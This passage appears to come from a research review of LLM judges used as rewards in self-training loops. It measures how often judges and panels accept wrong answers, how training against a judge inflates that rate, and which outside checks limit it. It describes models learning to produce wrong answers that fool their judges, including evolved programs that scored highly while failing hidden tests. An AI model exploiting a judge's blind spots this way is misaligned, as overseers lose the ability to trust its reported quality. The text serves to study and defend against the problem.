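In Chauhan and colleagues' code experiments, the judge accepted answers that misread "at most", an error that affects a whole kind of question. The error became more common in the runs where it was weakly planted. But the model already had this habit when the loop began, so those runs do not show that a few verdicts can create one.

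### A test with accepted errors

A direct test would need wrong answers that follow a recognisable rule. Suppose a model, when asked for the capital of a state or province, sometimes names the largest city instead, such as New York City instead of Albany. In one set of runs, the grader would accept this mistake on 12 training questions. In a second set, it would reject the mistake, and in a third, it would accept 12 wrong answers with no rule in common. All other verdicts would stay the same. Researchers would then count how often each model names the largest city for places it never trained on. The model should already make the mistake fairly often before training, because Egashira and colleagues found that rare patterns can disappear even when the checker rewards them.

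The next step would be a loop like Zhou's, in which the model grades its own answers, but with new questions in every iteration. The updated model would act as judge in half the runs, and a frozen copy of the original would judge the other half. After every iteration, the researchers would use a hidden answer key to measure the error rate and the false acceptance rate for each kind of question. They would test the models both with "I don't know" allowed and with it blocked, to separate a change in belief from a change in willingness to answer. They would need more than two or three runs per condition, because in one of Yue and Vance's more lenient settings, the share of former-state capitals that Llama lost ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs with the same judge.

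If the mistake spread to new kinds of question only when the judge was updated, freezing the judge would be enough to fix errors like this. If it spread equally with a frozen judge, the original judge's blind spot would be enough to cause the harm, and the loop would need an outside check.

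## Do stronger judges or panels of judges catch what one judge misses?

A developer who suspects that a judge has a blind spot could switch to a stronger judge, or use several judges and accept only answers they all approve. Either change helps only if the new judges reject wrong answers that the old one accepts, and keep doing so once a model trains against them.

### Stronger judges and stronger students

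Rajput and colleagues measured false acceptance rates before any training. In one series, GPT-4o mini judged answers to school-level word problems from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Rajput and colleagues conclude that more capable models make subtler errors. More capable models also get the easy problems right, so a larger share of their errors probably falls on problems that the judge finds hard too. The largest model made fewer errors in total, but the paper's rough counts imply that undetected errors still rose from about 7% of all answers to about 13%.

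In the other series, the 7-billion-parameter model answered hard competition problems with different judges. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, accepted 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right ones. Rejecting a right answer means that the teacher has to answer too in a cascade, and that a right answer is penalised in a training loop.

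A self-rewarding loop can't vary the judge and the model it judges separately, because they are the same model. Before training, Zhou's four Qwen3 models accepted 67%, 65%, 44% and 61% of their own wrong answers, in order of size, so larger models were not consistently better at rejecting them. A stronger judge is also a form of outside supervision, and a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger judge to use.

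### Training against a stronger judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do worse on answers from a model that trains against it. The table shows five of the fixed judges that Wang used to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which began with 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Right scored above wrong | f before training | f in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
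|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Larger judges held up better within each model family, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of the wrong answers. A judge's initial skill at ranking answers predicted the outcome better, though even the best judge's false acceptance rate nearly tripled. Training with that judge did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the small model being trained learned little even from true answers.

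Wang also asked whether a judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the model. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about six times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge had the larger lead, yet it reached Wang's threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more, but 12 pairings are too few to settle it.

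### Why judges can fail together

Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers and a panel accepts an answer only if all three do. If the judges err independently, the panel accepts 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the wrong answers.

Suppose that 50% of wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 70% of those and 10% of the other wrong answers. Each judge still accepts 40% of all wrong answers, but the panel accepts 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 17%. If training then makes 90% of wrong answers look plausible, each judge accepts 64% and the panel accepts 31%.

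For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which both accept a wrong answer into two terms:

f₁f₂ + ρ √( f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂) ).

The first term is the share of wrong answers that two independent judges would both accept, and the second is the excess due to ρ, the correlation between their errors. In the example, before training, ρ is 0.375, so two of the judges both accept 16% + 9% = 25% of the wrong answers.

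Zhou proves a more general result under a strong assumption. Each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer must depend only on a single shared signal, the answer's plausibility, and must never fall as plausibility rises. Given that plausibility, the judges' errors must be independent. The result covers every *monotone* rule for combining verdicts, including unanimity and majority voting. A rule is monotone if an extra acceptance can never change the panel's verdict from acceptance to rejection.

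Under any such monotone rule that accepts an answer when all the judges do, the panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as plausibility rises, and it approaches 1 if every judge's chance does. We can model each judge's decision by giving it a random number between 0 and 1 and having it accept if its chance of accepting is at least that number. With those numbers fixed, greater plausibility can only add acceptances, and under a monotone rule an added acceptance never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection.

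Panels can still help, since a unanimous panel never accepts more than its strictest member. The proof also assumes that judges share a single signal, but doesn't establish this for real judges. A judge that redoes the arithmetic and rejects a plausible answer because the sum is wrong would break the assumption.

### A panel from three families

Zhou tested a unanimous panel on answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after it trained on its own verdicts.

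| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own judge | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| All three must accept | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

These figures come from the mildest of three seeds, and the panel's average after training was 65%. In both columns, the panel differs little from Llama alone, so the other two judges added almost nothing.

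Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have jointly accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after. Correlated errors therefore explain much of the panel's weakness before training but little of it afterward, when each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even independent errors would often have coincided. The bigger problem was that training against one judge produced wrong answers that the others also accepted. Qwen3 14B, a larger judge from the model's own family, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after.

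Using the panel as the reward didn't solve this. The panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73% while the model's accuracy stayed the same. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which took no part in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. This rise was larger than in the self-judged run, although the two runs used different numbers of test problems. Training against the Llama judge alone left a judge–truth gap of 40 points, compared with 61 for the self-judge. A judge from another family therefore reduced the inflation but didn't prevent it.

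On code, a panel looked more useful. Two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while the strictest of the three accepted 26% on its own. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 7%. Zhou did not train a model against this panel, so its advantage may not persist under training.

### A vote that rejected the same right answers

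Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance's five-judge vote told right answers from wrong ones better than any single member did. But at the strictest threshold, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training on the vote's verdicts, one model refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the other refused to give 95%.

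The judges came from different developers but had similar blind spots. Among four of them, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Voting improved average accuracy by removing errors that only one judge made, but it left the errors that most of them made. A looser vote rejected only two and four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with it. Some of the loss may therefore come from the strict threshold, and a looser panel might do less harm than a single judge.

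### How often models from different developers make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

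where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority verdict of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9% of the time. Methods that weight judges by their reliability recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation among the judges.

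These figures probably overstate how often the judges were plainly wrong, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. People's errors also overlapped, though less. Their votes were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three tasks. Without labelled answers, a developer can't know which judge is best, so a panel can still protect against picking a bad one.

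*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Forecasting errors are also weaker evidence of a common blind spot, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

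Choosing judges from different model families may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 openly available models on the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, the share was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

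This is because about half of the joint acceptances came from the first term of the two-term formula, which depends only on how often each model errs. Two less accurate judges can therefore accept more false claims together than a more accurate pair, even if their errors are less correlated, so a more accurate judge from the same family can be the better addition to a panel. All of these studies used fixed questions or claims, so none shows how much the overlap grows when a model trains to satisfy the judges.

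### When combining models does help

In Rajput and colleagues' artificial task, a panel of judges reduced errors when its members' blind spots were independent. Each judge's blind region was chosen at random and again covered 70% of the inputs, and the panel rejected an answer if any judge did. With four judges, the false acceptance rate before training fell from 0.76 to 0.40, and the error that reached users after training fell from 25% to 14%.

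The four regions overlap on 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the inputs. The measured rate was higher because the judges sometimes accepted wrong answers elsewhere too. If all four had shared one region, the panel would still have accepted everything in that 70%. The experiment shows how much independence helps, but that independence had to be built into the setup. Four judges also require four times as many checks as one.

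Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, report a benefit from real language models. They use three measures of what goes wrong in self-reward:

- *Reward noise* is the average difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it deserves. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 60% of the samples and the right answer has 30%, the noise is 0.9, because 60% earn a reward they shouldn't and 30% miss one they should get.
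- *Self-feedback bias* is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward that the model's own samples would have given. At 1, the model fully determines its own reward.
- *Symmetry bias* is the ratio of missed rewards to undeserved ones, minus the ratio p/(1 − p) that random errors would produce for a model with accuracy p. A negative value means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

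Tan and colleagues found that undeserved rewards did more harm than missed ones. In majority-vote training on arithmetic, final accuracy was 57.6%. It rose to 83.1% when they corrected half of the undeserved rewards, but only to 74.8% when they corrected every missed reward. Part of this difference may arise because most of the vote's errors were undeserved rewards.

Their remedy is to train several copies of a model on different questions and pool the copies' answers to set the reward. They give partial credit to less common answers, especially when the copies disagree, and leave some answers out of the update. At the end, they merge the copies into one model. Compared with ordinary self-reward, this reduced reward noise and the bias towards undeserved rewards, and made rewards for wrong answers depend less on a single copy's votes.

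With two copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy on six competition-style tests rose from 25.7% to 37.5%. Majority voting by one model reached 33.0%, the best rival method without labels reached 35.3%, and training on true answers reached 38.9%. Prompting the model to judge answers instead lowered accuracy to 13.4%. On the arithmetic task, which isolates the effect of pooling, one model's vote reached 57.4%, a vote pooled across copies reached 67.6%, and the full method reached 71.5%. Training on true answers reached 93.2%, so the full method still left many errors.

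The copies' success need not contradict the results from Zhou's three families, even though the copies came from one starting model, because they did a different task. Zhou's judges graded an answer they could see, whereas each of Tan and colleagues' copies solved the question itself and could support a wrong answer only by producing it. Pooling their answers removes mistakes that only one copy makes, but a false belief from the starting model would appear in every copy and could still win the vote.

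The copies' independence also changed during training. At the start, the pooled vote was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. Separate training data raised this advantage to 4.9 points two fifths of the way through the run, but it had fallen to 2.1 by the end. Some of that decline could be due to the copies becoming more accurate. If the copies were also converging on the same mistakes, pooling would help less and less in a longer run.

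## Which outside checks stop the amplification?

Zhou's panel failed largely because all three judges could see the answer they were grading, and training produced wrong answers that persuaded each of them. Other checks use something besides a judge's opinion of the answer, such as an independent solution, a source document, a human label or a program.

### Making the judge answer first

Under answer-first judging, a judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Let w be the judge's error rate on the questions the model gets wrong, and s the share of those errors that match the model's. Then

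f = w × s, and therefore f ≤ w.

Zhou tested this bound on answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after it had trained on its own verdicts. When the same model solved the problems as a judge, without seeing those answers, it was right 93% of the time, so f could be at most about 7%. The measured f was 1%, meaning only about one in seven of the judge's mistakes matched the model's. The judge also accepted 97% of the right answers.

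The answer did not have to be hidden from the judge. Zhou compared two prompts that left it in view. The first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, and f was 0.719. The second made the judge write down its own answer first and accept only a match, and f fell to 0.012. The first figure is 65 points above the 7% limit, so the judge's inability cannot explain it. But the second prompt also replaced the judge's score with a matching rule, so writing the answer first may not account for the whole drop.

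Developers mostly use the first kind of prompt or none. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 settings where answer-first judging would make sense used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, and Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by following a typo that had been copied along with it.

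### An independent answer as the reward

Zhou then repeated the training loop, basing the reward on the judge's independent solution. Over three seeds and two iterations, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts f below roughly 0.01 with 95% confidence. On the same problems, the ordinary judge's f had risen from 0.65 to 0.89.

He also trained Gemma 3 12B with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the independent solver. In all three seeds, f stayed at about 0.005, including two in which self-judging had inflated acceptance. But the independent solver could write up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces), while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so some of the solver's advantage may come from its higher limit.

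The new reward kept wrong answers from earning credit, but accuracy stayed roughly flat in all these runs. In training this short, even using the true answers had raised accuracy by only three points, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement.

Zhou's judge also had an advantage that most loops would lack. The Qwen model got about 30% of these problems right when it answered without room to reason, but 93% when it solved them as the judge. In an ordinary loop, the model would also reason before answering, so the judge's solution would be another sample from the same model. An answer that the model gives with probability p would then pass with probability p. The most common answer would earn the highest average reward even when it was wrong, as in a majority vote. If a model misreads "at most" in 92% of its samples, it would accept that misreading about 92% of the time as the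 judge. The bound would still hold, but w would be so close to 1 that the bound would give almost no protection.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

In Zhou's coding experiment, where a judge helped choose among 16 programs per problem, the effect of answer-first judging depended on the judge's own ability. It cut the judge–truth gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but widened it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the 8-billion one, with a gap of 22.5 points.

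Gozel found a similar split with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs per round for twelve rounds, and each new round started from the two highest-scoring programs of the last. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which programs were correct.

One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. With the ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line that caused this error as a reason for a perfect score. With answer-first judging, no program in either run both scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

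On a second task, reading durations written as text, answer-first judging increased the number of highly rated but faulty programs from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations. In one run, the final programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as that solution, while the evaluator gave them 0.99. Under the ordinary judge, both runs recovered and ended with fully correct programs.

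Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses evaluators, recommends first testing whether the judge can solve the task. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus never solved the duration task, as the theory would predict. It solved the interval task only once, although answer-first judging had worked perfectly on that task. Gozel may have been lucky, because the judge committed to one solution per run. At a success rate of one in three, the chance of a correct solution in both runs is one in nine. Three attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a developer who relies on this test should make many more.

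A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts. Even when it did not solve the task before grading, only 4 of the 96 programs in its run both scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests. Its ability on this task evidently mattered more than its size.

The answers must also be comparable. Numbers are easy to compare, but two correct programs can look quite different, and two good summaries may not share a sentence. Someone or something must then decide whether they are equivalent, and the bound does not cover mistakes in that decision. With pictures, a judge that misreads the image will also commit to a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges on wrong answers with persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to answer the question first increased rejections by 13%, while telling them to decide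 conservatively increased rejections by 25%.

### Giving the judge the missing evidence

A judge that lacks the relevant facts can also do harm by relying on its own beliefs. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the answers to factual questions rejected 20% of the correct ones. It rejected 54% when it was also given the questions, and 15% when it had the source material. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and compare the model's answer with it, though the prompts were also worded differently.

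Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, check claims with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, was 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them. Chance is 50%.

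When the judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 98% as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. An irrelevant document of the same length increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. But on news summaries, adding a reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. The judge relied too heavily on the reference, which shows only one of many acceptable summaries.

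The greatest harm came when a system acted on an uninformed judge's reports. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work after each report and scored the results automatically. In the instruction-following test, the uninformed judge saw the response but not the instruction, which set requirements such as length and format.

| After one revision | Requirements met | Factual questions right | Maths solutions right |
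|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Error-free report from the answer key or checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Over three rounds on a smaller set of responses, the uninformed judge's reports lowered the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. A model that revised its work without any reports ended at 89.9%. In the larger one-round test, the model fixed about as many failures with the uninformed judge's reports (90) as without them (98), but it broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without them.

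The uninformed judge had an unusually hard task because it did not see the user's request. In a further test, the judge saw the request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if these were in separate instructions from the developer. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points after one round.

These rounds involved revision rather than training, and much of the damage came from false rejections. They show that a judge without the evidence can do more harm with each round, but not that accepted errors multiply. Having the evidence was not always enough. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still lowered accuracy slightly when it could see the maths problem, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three tests when it had the evidence.

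### Gold labels to measure the loop

A gold label is a correct answer from a trusted source outside the loop. A developer can use gold labels to measure the loop's behavior or to correct it in training. Without measurement, a developer may not know that errors are being amplified, though measurement alone does not stop the amplification. In Rajput and colleagues' cascade, the judge estimated an error rate near 3% while the true rate rose as high as 32%. They call a small, regular sample of gold-labelled answers the only instrument that can detect this discrepancy.

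The sample can be small if the problem is large. If 14% of answers are wrong, labeling 100 random answers will typically reveal 10 to 18 errors, clearly more than the three implied by the judge's estimate. But a sample this size would contain only one or two questions from a category as rare as the former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's training set. To catch damage there, a developer would have to sample each kind of question separately.

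The measurement questions must also stay out of training. A model can memorise the answers to questions it trains on repeatedly, and its score on them would then be a poor measure of how well it answers other questions.

### Gold labels to correct the loop

Rajput and colleagues also tested audits as training data in their artificial classification task. They checked a random 40% of items against the truth and used the results to correct the student. The error that reached users after training fell only from 25% to 22%.

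They explain that most audits landed where the judge could already detect errors. This does not fit their set-up, in which the judge's blind region covered 70% of the inputs and so should have received about 70% of the random audits. Most audits did not hit an undetected error, though, since these errors made up only a quarter to a third of all answers.

The student's limited ability probably mattered too. Even after training on the true class of every item, it was wrong about 25% of the time. The judge accepts everything in its blind region, so if the student's errors were spread evenly, about 17% of answers (0.7 × 25%) would still reach users as errors. By this rough estimate, training on audits could have removed at most about 8 points of error, and it removed 3.

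Targeting matters more when undetected errors are rare. If they make up 2% of answers, auditing 100 random answers will find about two. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose questions for labelling in majority-vote training on maths. For each question, it compared the credit GRPO assigns to the sampled answers under the vote with the credit it would assign under the true label. If the vote is right, the credit is identical.

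Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer and the other three are right. A majority vote then rewards the five wrong answers and not the three right ones, so a gold label would reverse all eight rewards. If all eight samples are wrong, a gold label can cancel the undeserved rewards, but there is no right answer to reinforce. Gold labels are therefore most useful when the right answer is among the samples but outvoted.

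The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks when 20% of the training questions received gold labels, with no labels and full labels for comparison.

| Questions that received gold labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% chosen by how the votes were spread | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% with the largest difference in credit | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
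| 20% with the largest predicted difference, doubtful votes dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen questions was no better than labeling none. Labeling the questions with the largest difference in credit added about 3 and 4 points over random choice for the two larger models, but nothing for the smallest. Finding those questions requires the answer key, so the practical method trains small classifiers to predict the difference from signals such as the spread of votes and the length of responses.

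The practical method did best partly because it also dropped questions that had doubtful votes and no gold label. The other ways of choosing questions also did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled questions and left out the majority votes on the rest. Much of the benefit can therefore come from not training on unreliable verdicts.

Rajput and colleagues propose auditing the answers about which the judge is least certain. This may not help, because choosing questions by the spread of votes gave no consistent benefit (third row of the table). A judge may be quite certain about answers whose errors it cannot see, and an audit guided by uncertainty would then miss those errors.

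*TraPO* (2025) also suggests that a few labels can help a lot. It uses labelled questions to guide training on unlabelled ones and reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. Gold labels still require someone who knows the right answer, and they can be faulty. In Yue and Vance's NQ-open runs, the answer key rejected over a third of correct answers.

### Checks that a program can carry out

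A fixed program does not become more lenient as the model changes. He et al. argue that a program that checks arithmetic, runs code or validates proofs stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model's answers become, and they see such checks as a more promising basis for long training than votes or confidence.

Their supporting experiment used the Countdown puzzles described earlier. Two small models checked their own solutions and kept improving even though their checks temporarily became less reliable. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, finding 3 × 5 + 7 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one calculation. Each model used a checklist to check whether the expression used only the given numbers, used each one once, and equaled the target.

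Both models ended with higher accuracy than when trained on the probability of their own responses. A version of the smaller model that already followed instructions well started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with either checking prompt. Only one of those prompts had worked for the basic version.

However, the model did this checking itself, and a program supplied the ground truth only for measurement and a comparison run. The experiment therefore shows that self-judgement can work when checking is much easier than solving. It is not direct evidence about mechanical checks, though a short program could have applied the same checklist without the temporary loss of reliability.

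### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even an exact checker can confirm only that an answer meets a specification, a formal statement of what counts as correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that an error in the specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the program.

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) explains that Lean does not check whether anyone has derived the answer, so it can accept an answer that solves nothing. If a problem asks for the sum of an equation's solutions, for instance, Lean can accept "the sum of the equation's solutions," which is true but useless.

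A false statement is less likely to pass, because it should have no valid proof. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three faulty statements that an AI system missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work while formalising results in statistical learning theory. The system kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends treating a proof that stays incomplete as a reason to recheck the statement. This would not expose a statement that is true but does not mean what its author intended.

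*AuXSpec* (2026) looked for such mismatches in about 3,100 programming problems. Each problem had two formal descriptions of a correct output, one of which a computer could run, and the researchers tried to prove that the two agreed. This exposed errors in 31 problems, or 1%. In 26 of these, they found a valid input on which the two descriptions disagreed. But the proof will still succeed if both descriptions make the same mistake, such as using "below" for "at most", so people also had to compare them with the original problem.

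If the model in a self-rewarding loop writes the specification, the checker can pass an answer based on the model's misunderstanding, as the interpreter did in Chauhan and colleagues' experiments.

### Choosing a check

The table compares the checks by what they rely on, what they cost and which tasks they suit.

| Check | Source of independence | Main cost | Suitable tasks | Errors it can miss |
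|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first judging | The judge's own solution | One extra solution per question | Questions with short answers that the judge can solve | Mistakes that the judge and model share |
| Source evidence | Documents or stated requirements | Finding the evidence and a longer prompt | Summaries, answers from documents, instruction following | Errors in the source, or ones the judge overlooks |
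| Gold labels | People or an existing answer key | Expert time for each label | Measuring any loop with knowable answers, or correcting selected questions | Errors outside the sample or in the key |
| Program or proof checker | Fixed rules | Writing and reviewing the specification | Puzzles, code, formal proofs | Errors in the specification |

Source evidence is the least independent of the four, because the judge still decides the verdict. Answer-first judging usually takes the least work to add, and one solution can be used to check every answer to the same question. An independent code key works similarly, but uses another model's program instead of the judge's solution. For images, the record from a program that draws the scenes could provide a mechanical check. Frozen labels and panels can limit the damage, but frozen labels preserve the original model's mistakes, and a panel can make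 the same ones.

A developer could check every answer with answer-first judging or a program, and use gold labels only for a sample of those that pass, sorted by kind of question. The labels could reveal a false belief that the model and judge share, or a specification that both have misread. Where the first check proves unreliable, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to drop the affected questions from training than to reward the judge's best guess.
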